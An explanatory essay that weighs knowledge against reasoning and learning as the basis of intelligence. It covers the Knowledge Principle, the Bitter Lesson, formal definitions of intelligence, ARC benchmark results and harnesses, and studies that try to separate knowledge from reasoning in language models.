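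Smith thought that much of what intelligent agents know depends on their circumstances and activities, and that Lenat and Feigenbaum had left this out. For example, to use the sentence "The last train leaves in ten minutes," a traveller has to know when someone said it, where she is and how far away the station is. She also has to want to catch the train.

This is a good argument against equating stored statements with intelligence. Newell would have agreed, since he ascribed knowledge only to agents that use it to pursue goals. The argument is weaker against a system that uses a large store of knowledge to act. Lenat and Feigenbaum always intended Cyc to have methods of inference, and a later system could combine such a store with a clock, a map and a means of buying tickets. That system might well catch the train, although whether its symbols would mean anything to it is still a philosophical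 question.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), made an objection based on the history of AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. He described a recurring pattern:

1. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a system.
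2. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
3. Progress then slows, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. A system that relies on large amounts of search or learning eventually overtakes it.

Sutton's examples include chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess were disappointed. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned from images replaced features that people had designed.

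Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that a computer with enough power could beat all humans at chess without the Knowledge Principle. They thought this worked only when the required level of performance was fixed, and that search would become less effective as researchers took on harder problems. Speech and vision are harder to dismiss as exceptions than chess, since both require broad experience of the world.

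A good reply is that Sutton's examples count against knowledge that people enter by hand, not against knowledge that a system learns. A network that learns to recognise cats has acquired information about how cats look, even though nobody wrote it down. Sutton's two favoured methods are search and learning, and the purpose of learning is to acquire something the system can use later.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned a great deal about Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study, but it still played far better when it also searched ahead. DeepMind reported that the trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead, which made it nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, the rating rose to 5,185, enough to beat the network alone in practically every game.

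Language models complicate the reply because their knowledge is learned, but mostly from text that people wrote. Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they are a way of using massive computation and also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. If that happens, it will show that text is a limited source of knowledge, but not that knowledge is unimportant.

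### Do language models support the Knowledge Principle?

Language models contradict part of what Lenat and Feigenbaum believed. They thought that people would have to write a large body of knowledge by hand before a system could learn effectively by reading. They considered it wishful thinking to hope that a neural network would work if only it were big enough. They also thought that much of a system's knowledge had to be explicit. Language models start with random parameters, learn from text, and store most of what they learn in a form that nobody can read directly.

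Language models give more support to the central claim. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that a program could understand ordinary language only if it knew an enormous number of everyday facts. To understand "The box is in the pen", for instance, it has to know that boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Systems that handled such sentences well arrived only after researchers had trained them on huge amounts of text about nearly everything, as the Breadth Hypothesis would predict.

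The success of language models doesn't show that knowledge was the main cause. A larger model trained on more text usually stores more facts, but it also gets more computation and more practice at following arguments. Developers then train it further on problems with checkable answers. Any of these changes might explain why it performs better.

Testing Lenat and Feigenbaum's knowledge principle would require a narrower definition of knowledge than theirs. If every good strategy counts as knowledge, no experiment could show that reasoning matters more. With knowledge limited to facts and rules about the subject of a task, the principle predicts that giving two systems the same relevant facts would remove most of the difference between them.

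Kim and colleagues found some evidence against this, since models given the same relevant facts still differed widely in their scores. But every model also improved when told how the rules relate to one another, so some of what they lacked was subtler knowledge. Calderon and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models with and without thinking. The stored knowledge was the same in both conditions, so recall improved because the models used it better.

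Neither result refutes the weaker claim that a system needs a great deal of knowledge before good reasoning can help. A stronger test would train two models of the same size with the same amount of computation and the same practice at reasoning, but give one text about a much narrower range of subjects. Researchers could then test both on unfamiliar problems, supplying every relevant fact. Familiar problems wouldn't work because, as François Chollet has argued, skill at a familiar task may reflect only prior knowledge and practice. If the model with narrow knowledge did equally well, that would count against the Breadth Hypothesis. If it did much worse, broad knowledge would be doing more than supplying facts.

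## Accounts that locate intelligence in reasoning and learning

Feigenbaum's motto about knowledge was partly a reaction to a program that kept its method of reasoning separate from its facts. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw built the General Problem Solver, which used the same procedure for every task:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and pick an important difference.
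2. Find an action that reduces this kind of difference.
3. If the action isn't possible yet, make it a new goal to meet its conditions.
4. Repeat until no differences remain.

Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which driving reduces. But the car's battery is flat, so the next goal is to get a new one.

The procedure itself contained nothing about cars or schools. For each new task, people supplied the possible actions and a table showing which differences each action reduced. With suitable tables, the program could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. But whoever wrote a good table had already done much of the thinking, and on harder problems the search still grew too large. Supporters of the Knowledge Principle concluded that the program's power came from the tables,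 but according to later reasoning-centred accounts, an intelligent agent should be able to work out such a table for itself.

### A score over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* turns this idea into a formula. Their verbal definition was about achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and the formula takes the widest range they could define:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

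- π is the agent, described as a rule for choosing its next action from everything it has seen so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
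- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the total, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and an environment with a 30-bit program about one in a billion.

Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to learn from what happens. Knowledge helps only if it increases the agent's reward, and a fact that holds in one environment is false in others. Knowing that fish oil thins the blood would be useless in nearly all of them. The fully informed agent could therefore score low if it learned slowly in environments that its knowledge doesn't describe.

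Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no method can find K(μ) in every case. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those may run for a very long time without anyone knowing whether they will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that longer and longer calculations can approach the true value. Their practical test instead runs an agent on a random sample of programs.

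The weights are also open to question. They express Occam's razor, the principle that if several hypotheses fit the data, the simplest is preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects this principle as a justification for the formula. An example with missing data shows why someone might object. Suppose a clinic loses touch with half its patients, and the other half have recovered. The simplest hypothesis is that the missing patients recovered too, but nothing in the clinic's records makes this more likely than that they stopped coming because they were too ill to travel.

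Simplicity also depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can change an agent's score drastically. The measure's weights therefore still contain assumptions about the world.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected to judging a system by how well it performs a task. He argued that developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He thought people misjudge chess programs by assuming they are like human players. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned the game, probably with an ability that would help her learn many other things, but a program may have no such ability.

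He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. His full definition uses the mathematics of information, but it comes down to a ratio. Leaving out some refinements, an agent that reaches a given level of skill at a task gets credit of

generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. Generalization difficulty measures how far the situations in the test differ from those the agent has practised. Prior knowledge and experience count only so far as they are relevant to the task.

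Suppose two agents learn an unfamiliar card game until each wins 70% of its matches against the same opponents. One needs 50 practice games and the other needs 50,000. If neither knew anything useful beforehand, the faster learner gets a thousand times as much credit, even though nobody could tell the two apart by watching them play.

But suppose the faster learner already knew a very similar game, and this was worth 49,950 practice games. The two agents then have the same total, 50,000, and neither looks more intelligent. And if either had already practised every hand that came up in the matches, the test would have required no generalization, so the agent would get no credit for passing it. (Chollet measures prior knowledge and experience in units of information, so counting games is a simplification.)

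This definition puts a fully informed agent at a disadvantage. Everything it knows about a task counts in the denominator, so it has to do something much harder than other agents to get the same score. That makes sense if the aim is to measure intelligence, but the score is a poor guide to what the agent can achieve. Someone locked out of her house, for example, needs a locksmith who can open the door, regardless of how many doors he practised on.

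*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, makes a milder criticism. One speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of it. This seems right, since a retired mathematician who learns new subjects slowly but still solves hard problems in her own field surely has some kind of intelligence.

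### The ARC tests

Chollet's paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test designed to be hard to do well on through extensive training or built-in knowledge alone. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by removing everything except the largest shape. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from task to task, and the tasks assume only the basic knowledge that Chollet thought people have from birth or early childhood, such as what an object is.

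*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a competition based on the test, says two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks. AI systems did badly for years but have now caught up. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original test and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes the third version, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. An agent sees a coloured grid and a list of legal actions. It has to find out what the actions do and even what counts as winning.

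ARC-AGI-3's scoring rewards agents that learn from few actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a level's score is the number of actions a good first-time human player needed, divided by the number the AI used, and then squared. An agent that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An agent gets no bonus for beating the person. A model can therefore score near zero without failing nearly every level, because it may have finished some of them with far more actions than the person needed.

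Scores rose quickly during 2026. The April revision of Henry and colleagues' paper gave 0.50% as the best result around the launch. The later figures below come from The Decoder, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on results released on 4 December. The last two columns refer to the harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

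| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

### Why one model has two scores

A harness passes each new screen to the model and determines what the model retains from earlier turns. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories instead of dropping them. A person solving a puzzle under Standard conditions would forget her thoughts after each move and have to rely on her notes.

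The 37-point gap between the two harnesses mostly reflects how well GPT-6 Astra retains what it has already worked out about the game. The gap can't come from a difference in stored knowledge, because the model has the same parameters in both harnesses. Scores at different reasoning-effort settings support this explanation. ARC Prize found that Astra's score with the Standard harness varied from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting. With the adapter, the score never fell below 96.7%, even with the reasoning setting turned off.

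An earlier dispute had shown how much this matters. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game when it kept its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, these settings gave the model an overall score of 38.3%, compared with 7.8% in the official harness. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because OpenAI reported a tripling, which fits Sol's 13.3% on the public games better than its 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

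Chollet replied that a harness is off limits if someone built it for the benchmark or put knowledge of the benchmark's format into it, but that general settings available to every customer are fair. This distinction is sensible, because a custom harness can contain much human reasoning. In one test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

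More general harnesses can also help a great deal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They reported 99% with two Claude models available before Opus 5. The figure covers only the public games, ARC Prize hasn't verified it, and the team reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. Still, the models seem to have achieved far more with the same stored knowledge by following a better procedure, though Lenat and Feigenbaum would have counted the procedure as knowledge too.

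### Better reasoning or practice on similar games?

Astra's behaviour is some evidence that it reasons well about new games. ARC Prize reports that it invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, which random trial and error would not produce.

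But Chollet's ratio also counts the knowledge and experience an agent had before the test. The number of actions measures a model's experience within a game, but not how many similar games it met in training. *ARC Prize 2025* reports evidence that a model was already familiar with the earlier tests. ARC files store colours as digits, and the model's reasoning used the right colour for each digit although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had apparently seen ARC data before. It had not necessarily memorised the answers, but it had more information about the test than the designers intended.

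In *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the technology company Cognizant reports training a very small model, with 75 million parameters, only on ARC data. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in the original test, so those tasks don't require broad knowledge of the world. But it solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, so the skill it had learned carried over to new tasks of a familiar kind and much less well to harder ones.

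The large models' gains on ARC-AGI-3 probably reflect both better reasoning and practice on similar tasks. The gains are too broad and too efficient to be simple recall, since the semi-private games aren't published. But companies have an incentive to train on puzzle games once a test becomes famous, and they don't disclose enough about their training data to estimate the effect. Without that information, nobody can calculate the denominator of Chollet's ratio, so even a perfect score doesn't establish how intelligent a model is by his definition.

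ARC Prize itself says Astra's result is not proof of artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real problems often lack. Faisal reports that the organisation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require creating new ideas.

### How stored knowledge might get in the way

Before the scores rose, ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why both scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 decided that one game, which was really about combinations of keys, might be Breakout, with bricks at the top and a paddle. It wasted its actions on that theory, a mistake that a player who had never heard of Breakout could not have made.

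Another common error, unrelated to false memories, was failing to combine separate discoveries. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but not that it should aim the container before pouring. It isn't clear that removing old games from its memory would have helped.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, thinks memorised knowledge holds models back. He told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that models rely on it too much and have trouble with anything that departs from what is common on the internet. While writing a program called nanochat, he used his own routine to synchronise eight processors during training. The coding models he tried kept responding as if he wanted the standard component, which he had deliberately left out, and he couldn't correct this.

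He suggested that poor memory is an advantage for people, because someone who can't memorise every example has to look for the general pattern. A model that can memorise the examples may have less need to look for it. He proposed removing much of the model's stored knowledge and keeping a "cognitive core" of strategies for solving problems, which might need only about a billion parameters. When asked a factual question, the core would detect that it lacked the answer and look it up.

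The argument has two parts that need different evidence. The first is that familiar patterns can mislead a model when it is solving a problem, which the Breakout and nanochat examples support. The second, that less knowledge would make the model better, doesn't follow from the first, since a model might keep the knowledge and learn when to ignore it. GPT-6 Astra presumably knows about Breakout too, and it did far better on ARC-AGI-3 than GPT-5.5. So knowing old games doesn't necessarily make a model misread new ones, although Astra might have done even better with less knowledge to distract it. Experiments that remove memorised content from a model test the second part more directly.

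### Can the core do without the examples?

Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, explains the appeal of a small core. A model looking for the most important email in your inbox shouldn't need to compute with parameters that store the order of the kings of England. Small models have also improved. GPT-3, which probably had 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on a well-known test of language, mathematics and general knowledge, while a later model 58 times smaller scored about 65%. Because the test includes general knowledge, these scores don't show that the small model reasons well without it.

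Goedecke doubts that reasoning can be separated from knowledge so neatly. People learn a technique from particular examples and can apply it generally only after a lot of practice. He suggests the examples may be "load-bearing", meaning that removing them would also remove the technique. A student who has forgotten every proof she studied may no longer recognise when to try proof by contradiction, even if she can still define it.

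Good reasoning may also need abstractions that small models lack. Goedecke cites Anthropic research in which a question about dogs activated only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, while a larger one also had patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on such ideas, and they need a lot of parameters, the core can't be very small. This casts doubt on a very small core but doesn't rule it out, because large models may contain useful abstractions along with a lot of trivia they could do without.

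Looking things up also requires knowing what to look for, which is easy to miss in the proposal. Swanson's search led him to fish oil only because he had first learned that the thickness of blood might matter. A core with an excellent search engine could answer most factual questions, but it might never run the search that leads to a discovery, because nothing in its memory would suggest it.

### A superintelligence that starts by learning

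Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, puts more emphasis on learning than on removing knowledge. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought current models resembled the first. His example illustrates much the same idea as Chollet's ratio.

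Sutskever observed that people don't begin adult life knowing how to do every job. He imagined a superintelligence as like a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Once released, such a system would go through a period of trial and error in real jobs. Copies of it could learn different jobs and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do.

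Sutskever's learner differs from the fully informed agent, but the two may end up alike, because a learner that has mastered every job has acquired a huge amount of knowledge along the way. His view is about where ability comes from and how a system handles a job that nobody has done before, and it doesn't imply that a surgeon could operate without knowing anatomy.

The program AlphaGo Zero also started with almost no knowledge of its task, playing Go. In 2017 it began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million, so by Chollet's definition the system was very skilled but not an especially efficient learner.

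Its designers also gave it knowledge that few learners have, namely the exact rules of Go, including how to score a finished game. It could therefore work out precisely what any sequence of moves would lead to. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero reached similar strength without using the rules to look ahead, but it still practised on a simulator that applied them perfectly. Nobody can give an agent the exact rules of a human body, so it can't discover a drug by practising millions of times on a perfect simulator.

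### Every learner needs some assumptions

Two arguments bear on whether a good enough learner could start with no knowledge. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past experience doesn't logically guarantee anything about the future. In the 1990s, the mathematician David Wolpert proved a related result for learning programs, known as the "no free lunch" theorem.

Suppose an agent has seen a light go on, off, on and off, and has to predict what comes next. Half of the logically possible continuations start with "on" and half with "off", so if all of them are equally likely, an agent that expects the pattern to continue does no better than one that expects it to break. Wolpert showed more generally that, averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen.

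A learner can therefore do better than chance only if its assumptions suit the world it is in. Legg and Hutter's formula favours agents that assume simplicity. Chollet builds basic ideas about objects into his tests, and he thinks the human mind is probably neither a blank slate nor a collection of special-purpose programs. AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the rules of Go and built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value.

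This is a conclusive objection to the idea of a learner that assumes nothing, but few people defend that idea. Some learners can still do better than others in practice, because our world isn't a random choice from all possible worlds. It has regularities, such as day following night and objects rarely vanishing. The theorem also doesn't show that a learner needs an encyclopedia. The assumption that simple patterns tend to continue can be stated in one line, and it helps with an enormous number of tasks. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that an agent would need about a million entries before it could learn well by itself. Reasoning-centred accounts also require something at the start, but they rest on the hypothesis that it can be much smaller and that the agent can learn the rest.

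## Whether knowledge and reasoning can be separated in one system

A small reasoning core that looks up its facts is possible only if reasoning can work without most of the knowledge that normally accompanies it. People who call knowledge and reasoning separable often mean something weaker. They may mean that we can measure the two separately, as with a vocabulary test and a logic test, or that one can fail while the other works, as when a student knows the rules of algebra but can't solve an equation. Or they may mean that someone could remove one and keep the other.

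Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others. For example, you can measure the light and heat from an old-fashioned light bulb with different instruments, but you can't switch off the heat and keep the light.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

In the 1940s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that human intelligence has two main parts, an idea he later developed with his student John Horn. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the shape that completes a pattern. Crystallized intelligence is the ability to use what one has learned, and psychologists measure it with tests of vocabulary and general information.

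Knowledge and reasoning change differently with age. On average, fluid intelligence peaks in early adulthood and then declines, while vocabulary and general knowledge keep growing for decades, often into people's sixties. A typical 65-year-old knows more words than she did at 25 but does worse on pattern puzzles.

Brain damage can also impair knowledge much more than reasoning, or the reverse. People with semantic dementia gradually lose the meanings of words and forget what everyday objects are for, but early in the disease they often still do well on pattern puzzles. In 1995, John Duncan and colleagues described the opposite problem in three people with frontal lobe damage. These patients still scored high on a conventional intelligence test, which includes vocabulary and general information, but more than 20 points lower on Cattell's pattern test. With only three patients, the study is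 limited evidence that reasoning can fail while knowledge mostly survives.

Among healthy people, however, the two abilities are correlated, usually at around 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Cattell proposed that people use their fluid intelligence to learn, so those who have more of it accumulate more knowledge. Good schooling and good health may also improve both.

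This correlation prevents a clean separation of knowledge from reasoning because a vocabulary score partly measures the reasoning that helped someone learn the words. People work out most word meanings from context, and those who are better at this learn more words from the same books. A statistician can subtract what the two scores share, but the remainder doesn't measure what the person would have known without any ability to reason.

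Learning also affects scores on tests of fluid intelligence. The average score of Dutch conscripts on a pattern test rose by about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. This was much too fast for genetic change, so something in their upbringing or schooling must have helped.

Fluid and crystallized abilities move in different directions with age on average, but the changes are correlated. In 2022, Elliot Tucker-Drob and colleagues reported from two large long-term studies that people whose fluid abilities declined fastest also tended to gain the least crystallized ability, or to lose some.

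### Fast answers and slow answers

Researchers can have a language model answer the same question twice with no memory of the first attempt, which they can't do with a person. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, used this to try to measure knowledge and reasoning separately. They prompted 15 models to give both a fast and a slow answer to multiple-choice questions. The fast answer was immediate, while the slow one started from an initial answer that the model then adjusted by reasoning step by step.

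They treated accuracy on the fast answers as a measure of knowledge, and the improvement from fast to slow as a measure of reasoning:

reasoning gain = slow accuracy − fast accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

A model that corrects 10% of the answers and spoils 4% has a gain of 6 points.

On a general test covering 57 subjects, the effect of reasoning depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over the models, it added 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but lowered scores by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. This is roughly what one would expect if the measures work, since calculation can help a model solve an equation but can't supply the date of a treaty it never learned.

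QwQ and an ordinary Qwen model both have 32 billion parameters, but QwQ's developers trained it to reason at length. Their fast accuracy was similar, at 77.7% for QwQ and 79.5% for the ordinary model. By reasoning, QwQ corrected 54.6% of its wrong answers, compared with 33.9% for the ordinary model. Training in reasoning seems to have improved the correction rate and left fast accuracy nearly unchanged.

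However, these measures don't fully separate knowledge from reasoning. A model can do some calculation before it produces its first word, so fast answers also involve reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking helps models recall facts, so some of the gain from slow answers comes from better recall.

The multiple-choice format also makes the corrections harder to interpret, because a model that guessed again among four options would correct a quarter of its wrong answers. The smallest Llama model corrected 29.4% and the smallest Gemma model 22.5%, so their corrections might reflect little reasoning. The smallest Llama model also changed more than half of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 7.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

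Yang and colleagues concluded that making models larger improves knowledge more than reasoning. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters corrected similar shares of their mistakes, 40.0% and 38.1%, but the larger model gained less because it had fewer than half as many mistakes to correct.

### Comparing scores across many tests

Wang and colleagues used separate tests for each ability instead of different ways of answering. They classified 24 benchmarks as mainly about knowledge or mainly about reasoning, and averaged each of 16 open-weight models' scores within each group. When they prompted the models to work step by step, the reasoning score rose for 14 models and the knowledge score for 9, but only the change in reasoning was statistically significant.

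Within a family of models, knowledge scores rose fairly consistently with model size, while reasoning scores rose less reliably. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' conclusion, although larger models also differ in their training data and design. But newer families tended to do better on both kinds of test, so the two scores tend to rise together in models, as they do in people.

The researchers also looked for differences inside three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to identify the correct option from a model's internal state just before it answered. On two knowledge tests, the classifier did increasingly well in the later layers of the network. On two reasoning tests, its accuracy for two of the models was barely higher than always choosing the most common answer would give, and for the third it was only modestly higher. This fits the idea that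 a model often has a fact ready before it starts to answer, but has to generate intermediate steps to reach a conclusion.

The benchmarks produced different proportions of near-zero values in the early layers, but the differences shrank when Wang and colleagues made every question end in the same way. They claim only that the kind of task is associated with the pattern of activity. They didn't disable any part of a model, so they can't say which parts do the reasoning.

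Their results also depend on how they sorted the benchmarks into two groups, because tasks fall on a continuum between knowledge and reasoning. A science question may require both recalling a fact and drawing an inference from it, so another team could reasonably put a benchmark of such questions in the other group.

One of their experiments raises doubts about what a knowledge score measures. When they replaced the correct option in science questions with "none of the above", the models' accuracy dropped sharply. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option had little effect, so the phrase itself wasn't confusing the models. A student who had recalled the answer would notice that it was missing. The models apparently got part of their score by choosing the option that looked most like a correct answer.

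### Knowing a rule and failing to apply it

A large gap between the same model's scores on knowledge and on reasoning would be better evidence that knowledge can be present while reasoning fails. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) reports such a gap in medicine. The study tested six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four kinds of clinical reasoning, with ten cases of each kind and ten answers per case. In each case, the model read a short description and decided whether a statement followed from it, contradicted it, or did neither. In a separate test, it judged whether a statement of the relevant medical principle was true. The models averaged 91.8% on the principles and 25% on the cases.

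In one case, a woman with severe kidney disease is taking metformin, a diabetes drug, at a dose that is dangerous for her. Models could explain that the drug might cause a fatal build-up of acid when asked about this directly. But in one answer to the case, a model failed to use this knowledge. It discussed the drug's usual benefits and never mentioned the danger.

The size of the gap is much less reliable. The models averaged 25% on questions with three possible answers, where guessing would score 33%. A score below chance often means that the test-takers understood the questions differently from the markers. According to the statement about the woman taking metformin, the treatment should control her blood sugar, reduce her risk of heart disease and protect her kidneys. Jullien and colleagues counted this as contradicting the description, because the dose is unsafe. But an unsafe dose can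 still lower blood sugar, so a careful reader might well answer "neither".

The marking may also be flawed in other ways. On questions about which risks are most serious, o3 scored 0%, while a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters scored about 26%, though the smaller model probably doesn't reason better about risk. The template for generating cause-and-effect questions lists "contradiction" as the right answer, but the discussion treats "neutral" as right.

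The test of principles was also easier because it had two possible answers instead of three, and its statement about metformin mentioned the kidney problem, so the model didn't have to identify it. Jullien and colleagues provide some evidence that models can fail to use what they know, but this happens less often than their results suggest. Kim and colleagues' more recent results support this, since the strongest model did about as well on questions with competing rules as on simpler ones.

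### When a stored fact conflicts with a premise

Reasoning can also fail because a stored fact interferes. If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? To answer, you have to ignore the fact that Paris is in France while still using the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this ability with yes-or-no questions about causes. The researchers varied how the premise in each prompt related to common knowledge. The models included GPT-4o, a version of GPT-4o with extra training on such questions, and GPT-5 with thinking.

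| Relation of the premise to stored facts | Example of a premise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with them | Heavy rain causes flooding | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | 60–75%, or about 90% with extra training |
| Contradicts them | Heavy rain causes deserts to expand | About 50%, the same as guessing |

The models could follow a chain of causes when the premise agreed with what they had learned, so the chain itself wasn't too difficult. The result supports the claim that stored knowledge can interfere with reasoning.

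But some questions were ambiguous. After the premise about deserts, the model had to decide whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. The intended answer was yes, because cacti grow in deserts. But the prompt included the instruction to "feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", and a model that did so might answer no, because too much water kills a cactus. Some errors may therefore reflect a different reading of which facts the premise was supposed to replace.

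To test whether the difficulty was unavoidable, Yamin and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on an invented set of facts. When they added practice with hypothetical premises only after this training, the networks learned the shortcut of repeating whatever name appeared in the premise. When they mixed the practice into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest kind of question. A network can learn when to set a stored fact aside, at least in a simple artificial world. Whether it does depends on how it is trained as well as on how much it has stored.

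Stored facts are one obstacle, and difficulty using newly learned information is another. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) describes a task in which a model must learn an unfamiliar structure from its prompt and then use it. Many reasoning models did markedly better than open-weight ones, especially when the structure was a simple line, but even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't solve the task completely.

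### Familiar problems in unfamiliar programming languages

Another way to test reasoning without much help from memory is to pose simple problems in a strange programming language. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, used two languages invented mainly for amusement. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. A Befunge program is a two-dimensional grid of symbols that the computer can move through in any of several directions.

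The tasks, such as sorting five items or calculating a factorial, are easy in Python. The prompts included the full rules of the language and some examples. Six models averaged 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. Even with ten examples, the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, wrote a correct sorting program in Brainfuck only 1% of the time.

Han and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning was tied to the material they had learned it from. They proposed keeping facts in a separate memory and using rewards to train models to reason from the start, instead of first having them imitate text. To support this, they trained programs to play Go on a small board. A program that learned only from reward won 66% of its games against one that had first imitated expert players, and 92% when the imitator was held more closely to its original habits. But they accepted that without this restraint, and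 with unlimited training, the two could end up equally good. So the restraint, rather than the imitation itself, may have caused the imitator's losses.

The gap between programming languages seemed to persist in newer models. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 problems in ordinary and unusual languages. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in five unusual languages, even with worked examples or several rounds of feedback.

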